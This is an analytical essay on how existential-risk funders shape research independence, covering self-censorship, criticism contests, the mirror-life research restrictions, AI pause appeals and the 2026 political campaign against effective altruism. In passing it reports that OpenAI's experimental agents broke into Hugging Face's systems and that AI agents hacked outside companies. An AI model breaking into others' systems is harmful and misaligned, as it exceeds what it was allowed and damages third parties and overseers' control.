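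Several commenters suggested having more funders. Suppose a grant-maker has a 50% chance of mistaking a sound but unorthodox proposal for a bad one. With a single funder, half of such proposals fail. With four funders who judge independently, all four reject only about 6% (0.5⁴), so a proposal they all reject is probably weak. But if the other three copy the first funder's opinion, half the proposals still fail. One commenter similarly argued that funders who agree too closely are little better than one. An extra funder with very different values may also pay for work that the first considers harmful.

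### The Gates Foundation and malaria

Scientists can also hold back criticism of colleagues because they share a funder. In February 2008 the *New York Times* reported on an internal memo by Arata Kochi, who ran the malaria programme at the World Health Organization (WHO). The Gates Foundation had put about $1.2 billion into malaria research since 2000. Kochi wrote that many leading malaria scientists were "locked up in a cartel" because their grants were linked to one another's. He said each had an interest in protecting the others' work, so WHO was finding it increasingly hard to get independent reviews of research proposals.

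A scientist in Kochi's position would look for a reviewer who understood the subject and had nothing to gain from the decision. In a small field with one dominant funder, hardly anyone might qualify. Kochi was not accusing the foundation of telling reviewers what to write. AI safety could also be short of independent reviewers, since Coefficient Giving supplies more than half of the field's funding that doesn't come from companies.

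Kochi did complain of pressure over one treatment. Scientists funded by the Gates Foundation were testing whether babies should receive a malaria drug at their routine vaccinations. Kochi thought the case for recommending the treatment was getting weaker, and said the foundation and its scientists had reacted aggressively to WHO's doubts.

Regina Rabinovich, who directed infectious disease work at the foundation, told the newspaper that it did not hold its scientists captive and that it encouraged outside review. The foundation's position on the treatment later gained some support from the US Institute of Medicine, which reviewed the evidence in 2008 and thought the treatment worth pursuing, and from WHO, which recommended it for parts of Africa in 2010. However, the foundation had asked for the institute's review, which would not have reassured Kochi. Even if he was wrong about the drug,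 he may have been right that independent reviewers were scarce.

Later scholars documented the concentration of Gates money more thoroughly than its effect on criticism. In a 2009 *Lancet* paper, David McCoy and colleagues found that the foundation's global health grants from 1998 to 2007 came to almost $9 billion, and that 20 organisations shared 65% of it. This supports Kochi's description of a small circle, but a list of grants can't show whether people in that circle reviewed one another's work too kindly.

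Katerini Storeng, who studies global health organisations, found a clearer case of people hiding what they thought a donor would dislike. Her 2014 article examined Gavi, a vaccine alliance that the Gates Foundation helped to launch. A former employee told her that he and his colleagues used to take down posters about strengthening health systems before Bill Gates visited, because they knew he disliked that part of their work. The journalist Tim Schwab reports in *The Bill Gates Problem* (2023) that academics call their reluctance to criticise the foundation the "Bill chill".

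These are anecdotes, and people who feel silenced are more likely than others to talk to a critic of the foundation. A direct test of Kochi's claim would compare the scores a set of malaria proposals received from reviewers who shared a funder with the applicant and from reviewers who did not. Neither McCoy's figures nor Storeng's interviews provide that comparison.

### Prizes for criticism

Effective altruists can fairly answer that few movements pay their critics. In 2022 the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's forum and conferences, hosted a contest for criticism of effective altruism. The organisers gave out about $120,000 to 31 of roughly 340 entries. The two main prizes, worth at least $20,000 each, went to detailed technical work:

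- Alex Bates, a health economist, found weaknesses in the model that GiveWell uses to compare charities.
- Jennifer Lin, a mathematician and physicist, reviewed a report that Open Philanthropy had used to forecast when transformative AI would arrive.

The judges also rewarded attacks on the movement's central idea, but with much smaller prizes than they gave for correcting its calculations. The physicist Michael Nielsen questioned whether people can healthily organise their lives around doing the most good, and Tyler Alterman wrote about how trying to do so had harmed him.

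It isn't obvious that they should have done the reverse. The blogger Scott Alexander argued during the contest that institutions find sweeping criticism easy to welcome because nobody in particular has to change anything. On this view, it takes more courage to tell a forecaster that her model is wrong than to tell a movement that it needs more humility. If he is right, Lin's review is better evidence of tolerance than Nielsen's essay.

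In one losing entry, a writer using the name Sven Rone warned that effective altruists had a conflict of interest because they depended on rich donors such as Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. Rone submitted the essay in September 2022, about ten weeks before FTX collapsed. Rone did not predict the fraud, and the judges could not have known about it. But Rone criticized the movement's dependence on a donor, which is the kind of criticism that a chilling effect would be most likely to suppress.

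Open Philanthropy's own contest, the AI Worldviews Contest of 2023, divided its $225,000 among six essays:

| Prize | Author | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Interest rates suggest that investors do not expect transformative AI soon |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Human evolution is no evidence that AI will suddenly leap beyond control |
| $37,500 | David Wheaton | AI systems are unlikely to fake agreement with their trainers' goals |
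| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | Comparable past events can provide a starting estimate of the risk |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | AI trained to imitate people is probably safe |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | Handling uncertainty properly makes low-risk futures look more likely |

At least five of the six gave reasons to think that the danger was smaller or further away than many of the funder's staff believed. But the contest covered only the probability of human-level AI by 2043 and the probability that such AI would lead to an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp's argument addresses neither, because it concerns whose values define a catastrophe and who should decide what to do about it. The contest therefore tested the funder's estimates but did not challenge its authority.

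Prizes also do little to protect critics who fear losing funding. Prize money in the 2022 contest averaged about $350 per entry. A researcher who thought an essay had a 1% chance of costing her a $100,000 grant would face an expected loss of $1,000 from writing it. Many people entered for reasons other than money, and contests may persuade some of them that the risk is lower than they thought. But the people with the most to lose would be the least likely to enter, so the judges could miss their criticisms.

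### Measuring self-censorship

The simplest method is an anonymous survey. Sam McCrabb and colleagues used one in 2021 to ask 104 researchers who had tested health programmes, such as ways to help people stop smoking, about pressure from their funders. Eighteen per cent said a funder had at least once made them feel pressured to delay, change or withhold their findings. A survey for existential-risk research should also ask people about criticism they never wrote down, and whether they were afraid of upsetting a funder, an employer or a friend. One commenter on Cremer's post proposed something similar, to find out whether there was a view that everyone held but nobody dared to express.

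In a small field, people may not believe that a survey is anonymous. Someone who gives her subject, seniority and country has nearly given her name. A list experiment avoids this by never asking for a direct answer. The investigator randomly splits the researchers into two groups and shows the first a list of four harmless statements, such as "I reviewed a paper last month". The second group gets the same list plus a sensitive one: "I have held back a criticism because it might cost me funding". Everyone reports only how many statements are true of them. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.3, the estimate is:

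share who held back = 2.3 − 2.1 = 0.2, or 20%

Nobody can tell which researchers make up the estimated 20%, and this secrecy makes the estimate imprecise. If answers typically vary by about one statement from person to person, a survey of 200 researchers would give 20% plus or minus 28 percentage points, which is useless. Reducing the margin to 10 points would require about 1,600 people. Few parts of existential-risk research have that many, so the method might work for AI safety as a whole but not for biosecurity or nuclear winter.

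Another approach uses published work and needs no one's cooperation. An investigator could count how often applicants criticised a funder's views before and after its grant decision, and compare those who won grants with those who narrowly missed. If critical papers fell from 10% to 6% of the winners' output but from 10% to 9% of the other group's, the grants would account for a drop of about three percentage points.

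Even that could be too low, because unsuccessful applicants may also avoid criticism while they hope to win next time. One way to avoid this problem is to study researchers in the areas that Good Ventures decided to drop in 2024. Those who knew it would not fund their subject again had less reason to please it, so a rise in their criticism afterwards would suggest they had been holding back, though some of the rise might only reflect resentment at losing the money.

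No published study appears to have used any of these methods to measure self-censorship in existential-risk research. The survey of AI safety and ethics researchers by Bo and colleagues asked whether they lacked funding for human studies, not whether they were afraid of losing funding. The number of researchers who have held back criticism of these funders is therefore unknown, and could be anything from a handful to a large part of the field.

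## Whether these groups restrict what other scientists may study

A scientist who dislikes existential-risk funders can usually apply to someone else, unless those funders persuade the others, or her government, to stop paying for her kind of work. Judging this complaint requires some idea of what freedom scientists are entitled to.

### The right to do research

Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, commits governments to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". It also gives everyone a right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress, so a ban on useful research can wrong patients as well as scientists.

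The UN committee that monitors the treaty said in 2020 that this freedom means researchers should be able to choose their aims and methods, cooperate across borders and reach their own judgments without undue influence. They should also be free to question the ethics of a project and withdraw from it. A biologist who urges her colleagues to abandon an experiment is therefore exercising scientific freedom herself.

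Governments may limit the right, but only by law and only to promote the general welfare. The committee adds that limits should be proportionate and that governments should choose the least restrictive measure that would work. Safety rules for dangerous germs are one example of a limit. The treaty binds governments, not charities, and the United States has signed but never ratified it. A private funder that turns down a proposal does not violate the treaty, because nobody has a right to a particular donor's money.

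Scientists have sometimes asked for limits on themselves. In 1974 a group of molecular biologists called for a voluntary pause on some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety precautions. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules for the research it funded. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) reports the historian Luis Campos's view that people now remember the meeting too fondly. In his account, Nobel laureates argued on both sides, and the participants settled down to writing guidelines only after lawyers brought up liability.

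### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right glove, but life almost always uses only one form of each. A mirror organism would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but Glickstein (2026), in the RAND paper *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, thinks scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years. The fear is that immune systems and the natural predators of bacteria would fail to recognise a mirror bacterium, which could then spread through people, crops and wild species.

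Public funders used to find the idea of building mirror cells exciting. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $4 million to a team that hoped to build them, and agencies in China and Europe supported related work, according to Ireland (2026) in *Danger in the mirror*. In *Opening remarks*, a talk to a scientific workshop, Smith (2025) quotes earlier warnings from a 1992 letter in *Science* and a 2010 article in *Wired*, but neither seems to have deterred funders.

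Then Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, took up the subject. Its staff had been studying catastrophic biological risks since about 2016, and one of them suggested looking at mirror life. In 2019 it began to fund Kevin Esvelt's work on biosecurity, including mirror life, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to Ornes, Esvelt took his worries to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, in 2022, hoping Relman would tell him he was wrong. Relman consulted ecologists and immunologists, but none could reassure him. By early 2024 Relman and James Wagstaff, a biologist at Open Philanthropy, were discussing the danger with John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute.

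In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. Some of those involved later co-founded the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund (MBDF), a nonprofit that organises meetings on the risk. Its funders include Coefficient Giving and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, and Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* lists it among groups supported by entrepreneurs' donations. Sloan's grant was for "scientist-led dialogues". The Sloan Foundation's *Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund* lists Wagstaff's name on the grant, so even this outside money seems to have gone to a project that Open Philanthropy's staff had helped to start.

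The funder very probably changed the direction of research here. A few years of paid investigation and private meetings achieved a great deal, after two published warnings had achieved little in more than 30 years. The funder is much less likely to have determined what the scientists concluded. Two of them had professional reasons to find the danger exaggerated. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had shared the NSF grant, and Glass had spent 20 years on work that he came to fear could help cause a catastrophe.

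The scientists asked that no one create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence showed that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They also urged funders to make clear that they would not support such work, as reported in Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024). They did not want to stop research on individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and may make longer-lasting drugs. JCVI's *Risks of mirror bacteria*, a web page from Glass's institute, recommends that this research continue. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, some of the scientists described themselves as passionate defenders of intellectual curiosity who seldom call for bans.

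Two of the authors wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that, to their knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. They left open which projects, in the range from making a single mirror molecule to making a living mirror cell, were too dangerous to fund.

### The scientists who objected

Ting Zhu makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, so he would lose more than most from a broad ban. He told Ornes that mirror organisms are far beyond present science, and he and others think a broad moratorium on early research would be premature. He would prefer general guidelines for all unnatural molecules and organisms that might threaten health.

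Much of the disagreement is about the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the structure that makes proteins in cells. Zhu thinks it is worth developing because it might produce drugs more efficiently than ordinary chemistry. Adamala thinks research should stop short of making one, because a mirror cell would need it. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, would prefer that nobody make one. He told Ireland he could accept it if nobody ever put it into a cell.

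Sebastian Oehm signed the warning and co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, so he has a commercial reason to protect the useful chemistry. He still wants the limit on research set well short of creating a mirror bacterium, according to BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026). He argues that a limit set just before the final step would leave no room for a small violation.

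David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, doubts the danger itself. He told BBC Science Focus that the evidence for mirror bacteria evading the immune system is not strong, because short mirror-image protein fragments have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas at Austin expects a mirror bacterium to compete poorly with ordinary bacteria. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, he also questioned raising the alarm so long before the technology exists.

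Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was at first unworried about mirror bacteria because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind when he considered the earlier steps, in which immune cells have to detect an invader using receptors that are themselves left- or right-handed. Nobody can test a mirror bacterium to find out, because none exists and the point is to avoid making one. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is offering grants for safer experiments on how immune systems respond to mirror molecules. Because these experiments could show that the fear is exaggerated, they are a better use of money than another meeting.

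It is too early to tell whether the warning has held back useful chemistry. An investigator could compare grant applications for work on mirror molecules with those for work on other artificial molecules. Suppose mirror-molecule applications fall from 50 a year to 40 after the warning, while the others grow by 10%. Without the warning, mirror-molecule applications might also have grown by 10%, to 55, so the estimated loss would be 15 a year. Some of those 15 would have been for work towards a mirror cell, which the warning was meant to discourage, and the rest would be the loss to useful chemistry.

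### What academies, funders and governments decided

By late 2026 many organisations had taken a position, but few had done anything that would stop a determined scientist.

| Body | Decision | Effect on a scientist who disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 100 people at a 2025 Asilomar anniversary meeting | Mirror life should not be created unless research convincingly shows that it poses no severe risk | None |
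| Conference at the Institut Pasteur, June 2025 | Mirror organisms should not be created | None |
| UK Research and Innovation, a public funder, October 2025 | Added mirror biology to its guidance on research open to misuse | Possibly more scrutiny |
| UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee | Recommended a precautionary global moratorium | None |
| Sloan and several other American funders | Will not pay for research aimed at mirror life | Fewer places to apply |
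| US government, July 2026 | Banned federal funding for creating mirror organisms | Loss of the largest source of money |

The UNESCO committee is a panel of experts, and a UNESCO planning note for the committee's study of synthetic biology carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of member states. Fady told Ireland he was disappointed that the major scientific bodies had not declared a moratorium. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's prediction question *Will any major international non-governmental research funders implement specific policies* is about whether such funders will adopt restrictions or oversight by the end of 2030.

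Some of this agreement is less independent than it looks. A sponsor can decide how often scientists meet and on what subject, though it can't dictate what several hundred of them think. MBDF asked the US National Academies for a workshop on mirror biology, and the Academies list it as the sponsor. It also wrote the press release that the Institut Pasteur links to for an account of the June conference. Public money has supported some of the debate too. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes a meeting on safety and security in the United States that NIH and MBDF both supported.

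The United States Government's *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) went furthest. It prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a germ more harmful, and a footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms in this category. Researchers who fail to recognise and report prohibited work can become ineligible for federal life science funding for up to five years. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance.

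The ban does not cover privately funded research, and the government says it would need further legislation to stop such work. However, universities that receive federal money must report this kind of research every year, whoever pays for it. The policy also encourages journals to consider stricter review for borderline studies.

The ban may cover more research than the scientists requested. They wanted funders to refuse projects that aimed to create a mirror bacterium. The government prohibits research with a "substantial risk" of a banned outcome, whatever its goal, and sends less clear cases to an outside panel. An American chemist who wanted to build a mirror ribosome might have to convince that panel, depending on whether officials count the project as work with a biological agent.

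The policy carries out a presidential order on gain-of-function research, which had been controversial for years, so the *Science* article is not responsible for all of it. The infectious disease specialists quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) worry about preparation for future outbreaks, which has little to do with mirror life. *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, a commentary by the virologist Wain-Hobson (2026), however, welcomes the footnote as in line with what many of the article's signatories were thinking. The scientists had briefed the White House, NIH and NSF in 2024, so their campaign is the most likely reason that the policy includes mirror organisms at all.

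### Two appeals to stop AI research

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has asked for much larger restrictions but obtained much less. In an open letter in March 2023, it called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. FLI wanted the time used to develop shared safety rules. It did not ask for a pause in all AI research, and most university researchers could have carried on as before because few organisations could afford a system larger than GPT-4.

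No leading company announced a pause in response. Google revealed in May 2023 that it was training Gemini, its next large model, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched a new AI company in July. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5. But he also criticised the letter for lacking technical detail, so his statement is weak evidence that FLI caused the delay.

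In October 2025 FLI published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing AI that would outperform people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would stay in place until there was broad scientific agreement that such AI could be developed safely, and strong public support for doing so. With no end date, this was a bigger request than a six-month pause. It would also be harder to enforce, because nobody knows in advance which experiment would produce superintelligence. A government that applied the ban cautiously might restrict a great deal of ordinary research. No government had enacted it by the autumn of 2026.

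Several AI company leaders did call for slower development in September 2026. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that they did so after AI agents had hacked outside companies. Those incidents explain the timing much better than a statement from the previous year does.

*AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*, an opinion article in Mint, asks whether the stakes in AI are too high for researchers to copy the biologists. A large part of the difficulty is probably that AI companies have more to lose by changing course. Biologists who gave up on mirror bacteria could still work on mirror proteins or ordinary synthetic cells, and no company was selling mirror bacteria. An AI company that stopped training larger models would risk losing its customers and investors to a rival.

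### The 2026 campaign against effective altruism

President Trump's administration, which feared losing ground to China, responded angrily to the calls for slower AI development. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that David Sacks, a Trump adviser who had overseen AI policy, said groups linked to effective altruism formed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pushing for regulation that could make America less competitive. Yáñez-Richards (2026) reports in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* that Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, compared concern for AI safety to Marxism-Leninism.

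Sacks is right that Coefficient Giving funds AI policy work as well as research, which it does openly. But his term "industrial complex" also suggests that the groups exaggerate the danger because they make their living from it. Their jobs do give them some incentive to exaggerate, just as Anthropic's or Nvidia's revenue gives their executives an incentive to favour other policies. To show that this incentive affected what the groups said, Sacks would need evidence that they made claims they had reason to doubt.

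A memo attacking effective altruism circulated in the White House later in September. Curi and Caputo found that its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work there, although news reports have called it a White House memo. The memo accuses the movement of having "built the AI-doom pipeline" and of valuing "shrimp over families". It names Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, among the people who built the movement's network. Amodei had early ties to the movement, including as an adviser to Open Philanthropy, but says he is not a member. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to a giving pledge that two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, started in 2009.

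### The Stanford Review's account

The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, has made the most detailed case. It alleges a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win support for a government-imposed slowdown. In its account, they exploited OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its experimental agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The events it links include:

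- an open letter by AI company employees, called Pacing the Frontier
- a report on the break-in by the research groups METR and Redwood Research
- the public resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher
- an essay by Amodei calling for slower development

Several of its claims about the people involved need correcting or qualifying:

| Claim | Check |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn founded and leads FLI | He is one of its five founders and one of its five directors. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre have held the senior posts. |
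| Tallinn founded and leads the Survival and Flourishing Fund | He is its main donor, but other people organise it. |
| Beth Barnes founded METR inside Paul Christiano's research centre | This is broadly right. METR became independent in 2023. |
| Buck Shlegeris founded Redwood Research | He did, with others. |
| Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, is an effective altruist | He belongs to a separate movement for technological progress, and has written about where it differs from effective altruism on existential risk. |
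| Two congressmen accepted donations from Anthropic | US law bars companies from giving directly to candidates for Congress. The money must have come from employees or a political committee. |

The newspaper also links Encode AI, which helped organise the employees' letter, to the movement through the group's donors. It doesn't mention that Sneha Revanur founded the group in 2020, as a high-school student in California, to oppose the use of algorithms in bail decisions. This is one of the present harms that critics of existential-risk research want more people to work on.

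Even accurate links of this kind are weak evidence of a plan. Suppose that 70% of AI safety groups have received money from Coefficient Giving. If three of them react to the same news without speaking to each other, there is still a 34% chance (0.7³) that all three share that funder. Many also know each other from the same courses and forums. Money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund is even weaker evidence of control. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, the blogger thezvi (2025), one of the fund's recommenders, writes that he did not have time to investigate all the promising applicants seriously, let alone direct their work.

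Some of the newspaper's evidence is better. Encode AI and another nonprofit, Guidelight AI Standards, gave the employees' letter "organizational support", so those two groups did work together publicly. The *Wall Street Journal* published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he announced his resignation on X, and Encode's general counsel was among the first to repost the announcement, so somebody had clearly prepared the publicity. But people who resign in protest often speak to a journalist beforehand, and nothing in the account connects Coxon's preparations to METR's report or Amodei's essay.

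The newspaper does not prove a coordinated campaign, because it offers no messages between the groups, no shared plan, and no grant made on condition that they act together. It also describes the break-in as a "standalone" incident, which means the groups could not have planned their response before July. The evidence fits like-minded people who saw an opportunity and sometimes helped each other, as lobbyists on most issues do.

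### How the groups replied

Earlier in 2026, Coefficient Giving responded to criticism of its past grants for criminal justice reform. Its spokesperson said in Fox News' *Philanthropy group ripped for bankrolling 'radical' defund the police, anti-ICE groups* that the grants were meant to improve public safety, reduce government spending and keep families together, and that they had ended in 2021. This response does not address the charge about AI. In July, Coefficient Giving's chief executive said he did not expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role", which is more relevant, but he was talking about funding, not political influence.

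Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, thinks the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" that people sometimes misinterpret them. He says the attention is a chance to explain them better, according to *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (Khaleej Times, 2026), an AFP report from November. His organisation supports the movement without directing it, and Sjir Hoeijmakers, head of the charity Giving What We Can, is glad that the movement has no leader. This counts against central command, but a few well-funded organisations can coordinate without it.

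Peter Singer, the philosopher whose 1972 essay on famine inspired the movement's founders, at first thought the Defense Department's post was satire. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, he cites GiveWell's estimate that the donations it has guided will save more than 340,000 lives. He also notes Alan Turing's warning in the 1950s that machines might take control. The GiveWell estimate is a good answer to the memo's caricature of people who put shrimp before families, but it does not answer Sacks's complaint, because a movement can save many lives from malaria and still lobby for bad AI laws.

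### When advocacy becomes restriction

Scientists can ignore an open letter but not a funding rule, and this distinction makes most of the cases here easy to classify. FLI's two statements remained advocacy. The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA was also advocacy, although nearly everyone complied, and it became a restriction when NIH attached rules to its grants. The warning about mirror life became a restriction in July 2026, at least for American scientists who depend on federal money.

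A refusal by a single funder is harder to classify. Sloan's decision does a scientist little harm if 20 other funders would consider her proposal. The US government pays for more than half of the research at American universities, so its refusal can end a project. By the same reasoning, Coefficient Giving could restrict AI safety research outside companies just by declining to fund a topic. In mirror biology, it instead got its way by convincing people who controlled other money.

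Informal pressure can also restrict research before anyone makes a rule. A young chemist might drop a mirror-molecule project because she expects reviewers to think it reckless. Ornes suggests that some scientists may already be censoring themselves. A funder that pays for a warning is partly responsible for such self-censorship, even if the warning explicitly exempts the chemist's work.

The officials who wrote the federal policy made their own decision, but the people who asked for it share responsibility. Coefficient Giving can't claim both that its biosecurity grants helped prevent a catastrophe and that it had no part in the resulting ban.

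A restriction can still be justified. The ban on creating mirror organisms does well on the UN committee's proportionality test, because even enthusiasts for mirror chemistry do not need a living mirror cell, and the possible harm is enormous. A ban on mirror ribosomes would be harder to defend, because it would block a possible way of making drugs in order to prevent a step that many scientists think is still far off. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories*, a project description, notes that there is no established way to decide which research to restrict and which only to monitor.

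The same test applies to the administration's campaign. Officials who denounce effective altruism are advocating, even when they are rude. The administration would be restricting science if agencies refused grants to researchers because Coefficient Giving had once funded them. Researchers may become more cautious before that happens, as many did when members of Congress attacked their NIH grants in 2003.

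## Which safeguards protect researchers' independence

A researcher wary of an existential-risk funder can check how it chooses projects, what its contracts allow and what it discloses to readers. Most evidence on whether safeguards in these areas work comes from medicine, where companies and universities have argued over them for decades.

### Advisory boards

An outsider can infer little about a board's role from the name "advisory board". Some boards decide which grants to make, some comment on staff decisions, and others mainly lend the organisation their members' names.

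A board with the final say over grants can stop a founder from rewarding friends or dropping a critic. The Future of Life Institute works roughly this way. Its five directors are in charge, and its largest donor, Buterin, is not one of them. A board protects grantees only if its directors are willing to overrule the people who appointed them.

A funder can more easily bypass a board that only comments. The scientific advisory board of the tobacco industry's research council reviewed ordinary applications, but the companies' lawyers also picked "special projects" that never went to the board. The board's scientists could have reviewed every application they received honestly and still made the special projects look more respectable.

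The Lifeboat Foundation, which has more than 3,000 advisers, claims that its boards provide "action as well as words". It considers most other boards too small to do more than advise. On its press page, the foundation says members have written reports, donated money, made educational videos, joined the staff, and given input on matters from web design to grant proposals, but it lists nothing that amounts to a vote on grants.

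There is also little sign of discussion across the Lifeboat Foundation's boards. Eric Klien, the founder, set up a general mailing list for all the advisers, and the foundation's Google Groups archive lists 40 conversations. Many boards have their own lists, so this record is incomplete. Klien's profile in the foundation's *Advisory Board* refers to five Nobel laureates on the boards, two of whom have died and now belong to an "Advisory Memorial Board". Sonia Arrison, a writer on one of the boards, described the foundation to the *New York Times* in 2010 as "basically a Website, that raises money for various things".

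So board members mostly lend their names, although some volunteer to do more. The Lifeboat Foundation tells potential members that a larger membership gives it "more muscle" with lawmakers and the press, and a long list of advisers probably helps in the same way. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank, was more open about this when it announced 17 new advisers and said their purpose was to help promote its mission (IEET, 2015).

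Advisers who lend their names may not know what they are endorsing. Elon University's *Janna Anderson named to Lifeboat Foundation advisory board*, a notice about a communications professor, repeats the foundation's description of itself as "dedicated to encouraging scientific advancements". In a 2007 guest post on the blog Atlas Shrugs, Klien quoted that phrase from the mission statement and called his approach a "Trojan Horse meme". He wrote that, to raise money, he was wrapping his goals in the language of a "Religion of Science", which he considered a danger to humanity.

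To find out what a funder's board does, a researcher can ask how often it has rejected something the staff or the donor wanted. If it never has, its members' reputations are no evidence that the funder's grants are independent.

### Outside peer review

Peer review protects applicants from favouritism and readers from weak methods. For example, a good reviewer of the classroom exercise on chatbots and pandemics would have asked for a comparison group that used only a search engine.

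Reviewers can only support the proposals they receive. Suppose that 50 researchers expect AI to be very dangerous and 50 expect the danger to be small. A donor's call for proposals describes the danger as grave, so 45 of the worried researchers apply and only five of the sceptics. If fair reviewers fund a fifth of the applications from each side, they will support nine worried researchers and one sceptic, entirely because of how the call described the danger.

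Peer review therefore only partly answers the charge that funders tilt findings, and it barely addresses the charge that they steer the agenda. A donor could do better by letting outside scientists amend the call for proposals before it is published, or by reserving some money for proposals that dispute the call's premise. Naming the reviewers afterwards would also help, but the Future of Life Institute declined to do this in 2015.

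The evidence on how well reviewers judge quality is mixed. Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) found that, among more than 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), projects with better reviewer scores produced more papers and citations, even after allowing for the applicants' past records. But when Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers score 25 NIH applications, two reviewers of the same application agreed no more closely than reviewers of different applications. All 25 had eventually won funding, so they were harder to tell apart than a normal batch.

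In an experiment at a medical school, Kevin Boudreau and colleagues (2016) found that reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. Peer review is probably better at keeping out weak work than at protecting unusual work, so a critic with an unorthodox proposal may need a different safeguard.

### Spreading the decision

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lets a single enthusiastic recommender fund a proposal, which gives unorthodox proposals a better chance. In its S-Process (short for "simulation process"), software combines the recommenders' curves for the applicants with Tallinn's curves for the recommenders. The recommenders discuss the applicants and revise their curves over several meetings.

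Recommenders also declare conflicts of interest. In past rounds, a recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but could not recommend money for it. Another recommender can still fund the applicant, which limits the rule's effect on its chances.

A simplified example shows why one supporter can be enough. Ana and Ben have $400,000 to allocate in steps of $100,000. Each scores the good that a first and a second step would do for three applicants:

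| Applicant | Ana's scores | Ben's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 9, then 6 | 0, then 0 |
| Forecasting group | 5, then 4 | 6, then 3 |
| Training course | 0, then 0 | 8, then 4 |

If the donor trusts them equally, each directs two steps. Ana gives both of hers to the laboratory, because its second step (6) beats the forecasters' first (5). Ben gives one to the course (8) and one to the forecasters (6). The results would be different if the donor trusted Ben more, or if the software simply averaged their scores:

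| Method | Laboratory | Forecasting group | Training course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben direct two steps each | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Ana directs one step and Ben three | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Average of their scores | $100,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |

If the donor trusts Ana and Ben equally, the laboratory gets the most money even though Ben thinks it is worthless. Averaging favours the forecasters, whom Ana and Ben both quite like. When the donor shifts trust one step from Ana to Ben, $100,000 moves from the laboratory to the course, although neither of them has changed their mind.

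The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) prefers projects that excite at least one recommender to projects that everyone finds acceptable, according to a summary of its *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*. The 2025 round included a simulated recommender that averaged the recommenders' curves and accounted for $3.58 million of the round's $34.33 million, or about 10%.

Dividing funding decisions among several recommenders is a good answer to the fear that one hostile official can end a critic's funding. It does much less to prevent agenda steering, because the donor still sets the priorities. Zvi Mowshowitz, a recommender in three rounds, explains in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* that recommenders judge applicants by Tallinn's charitable goals. Under the 2026 rules, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the donor draw up the list of possible recommenders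 together. The fund also notes, in a general description of the process, that funders "always have final say". In 2025, 12 people divided up the money, and 86% of it still went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

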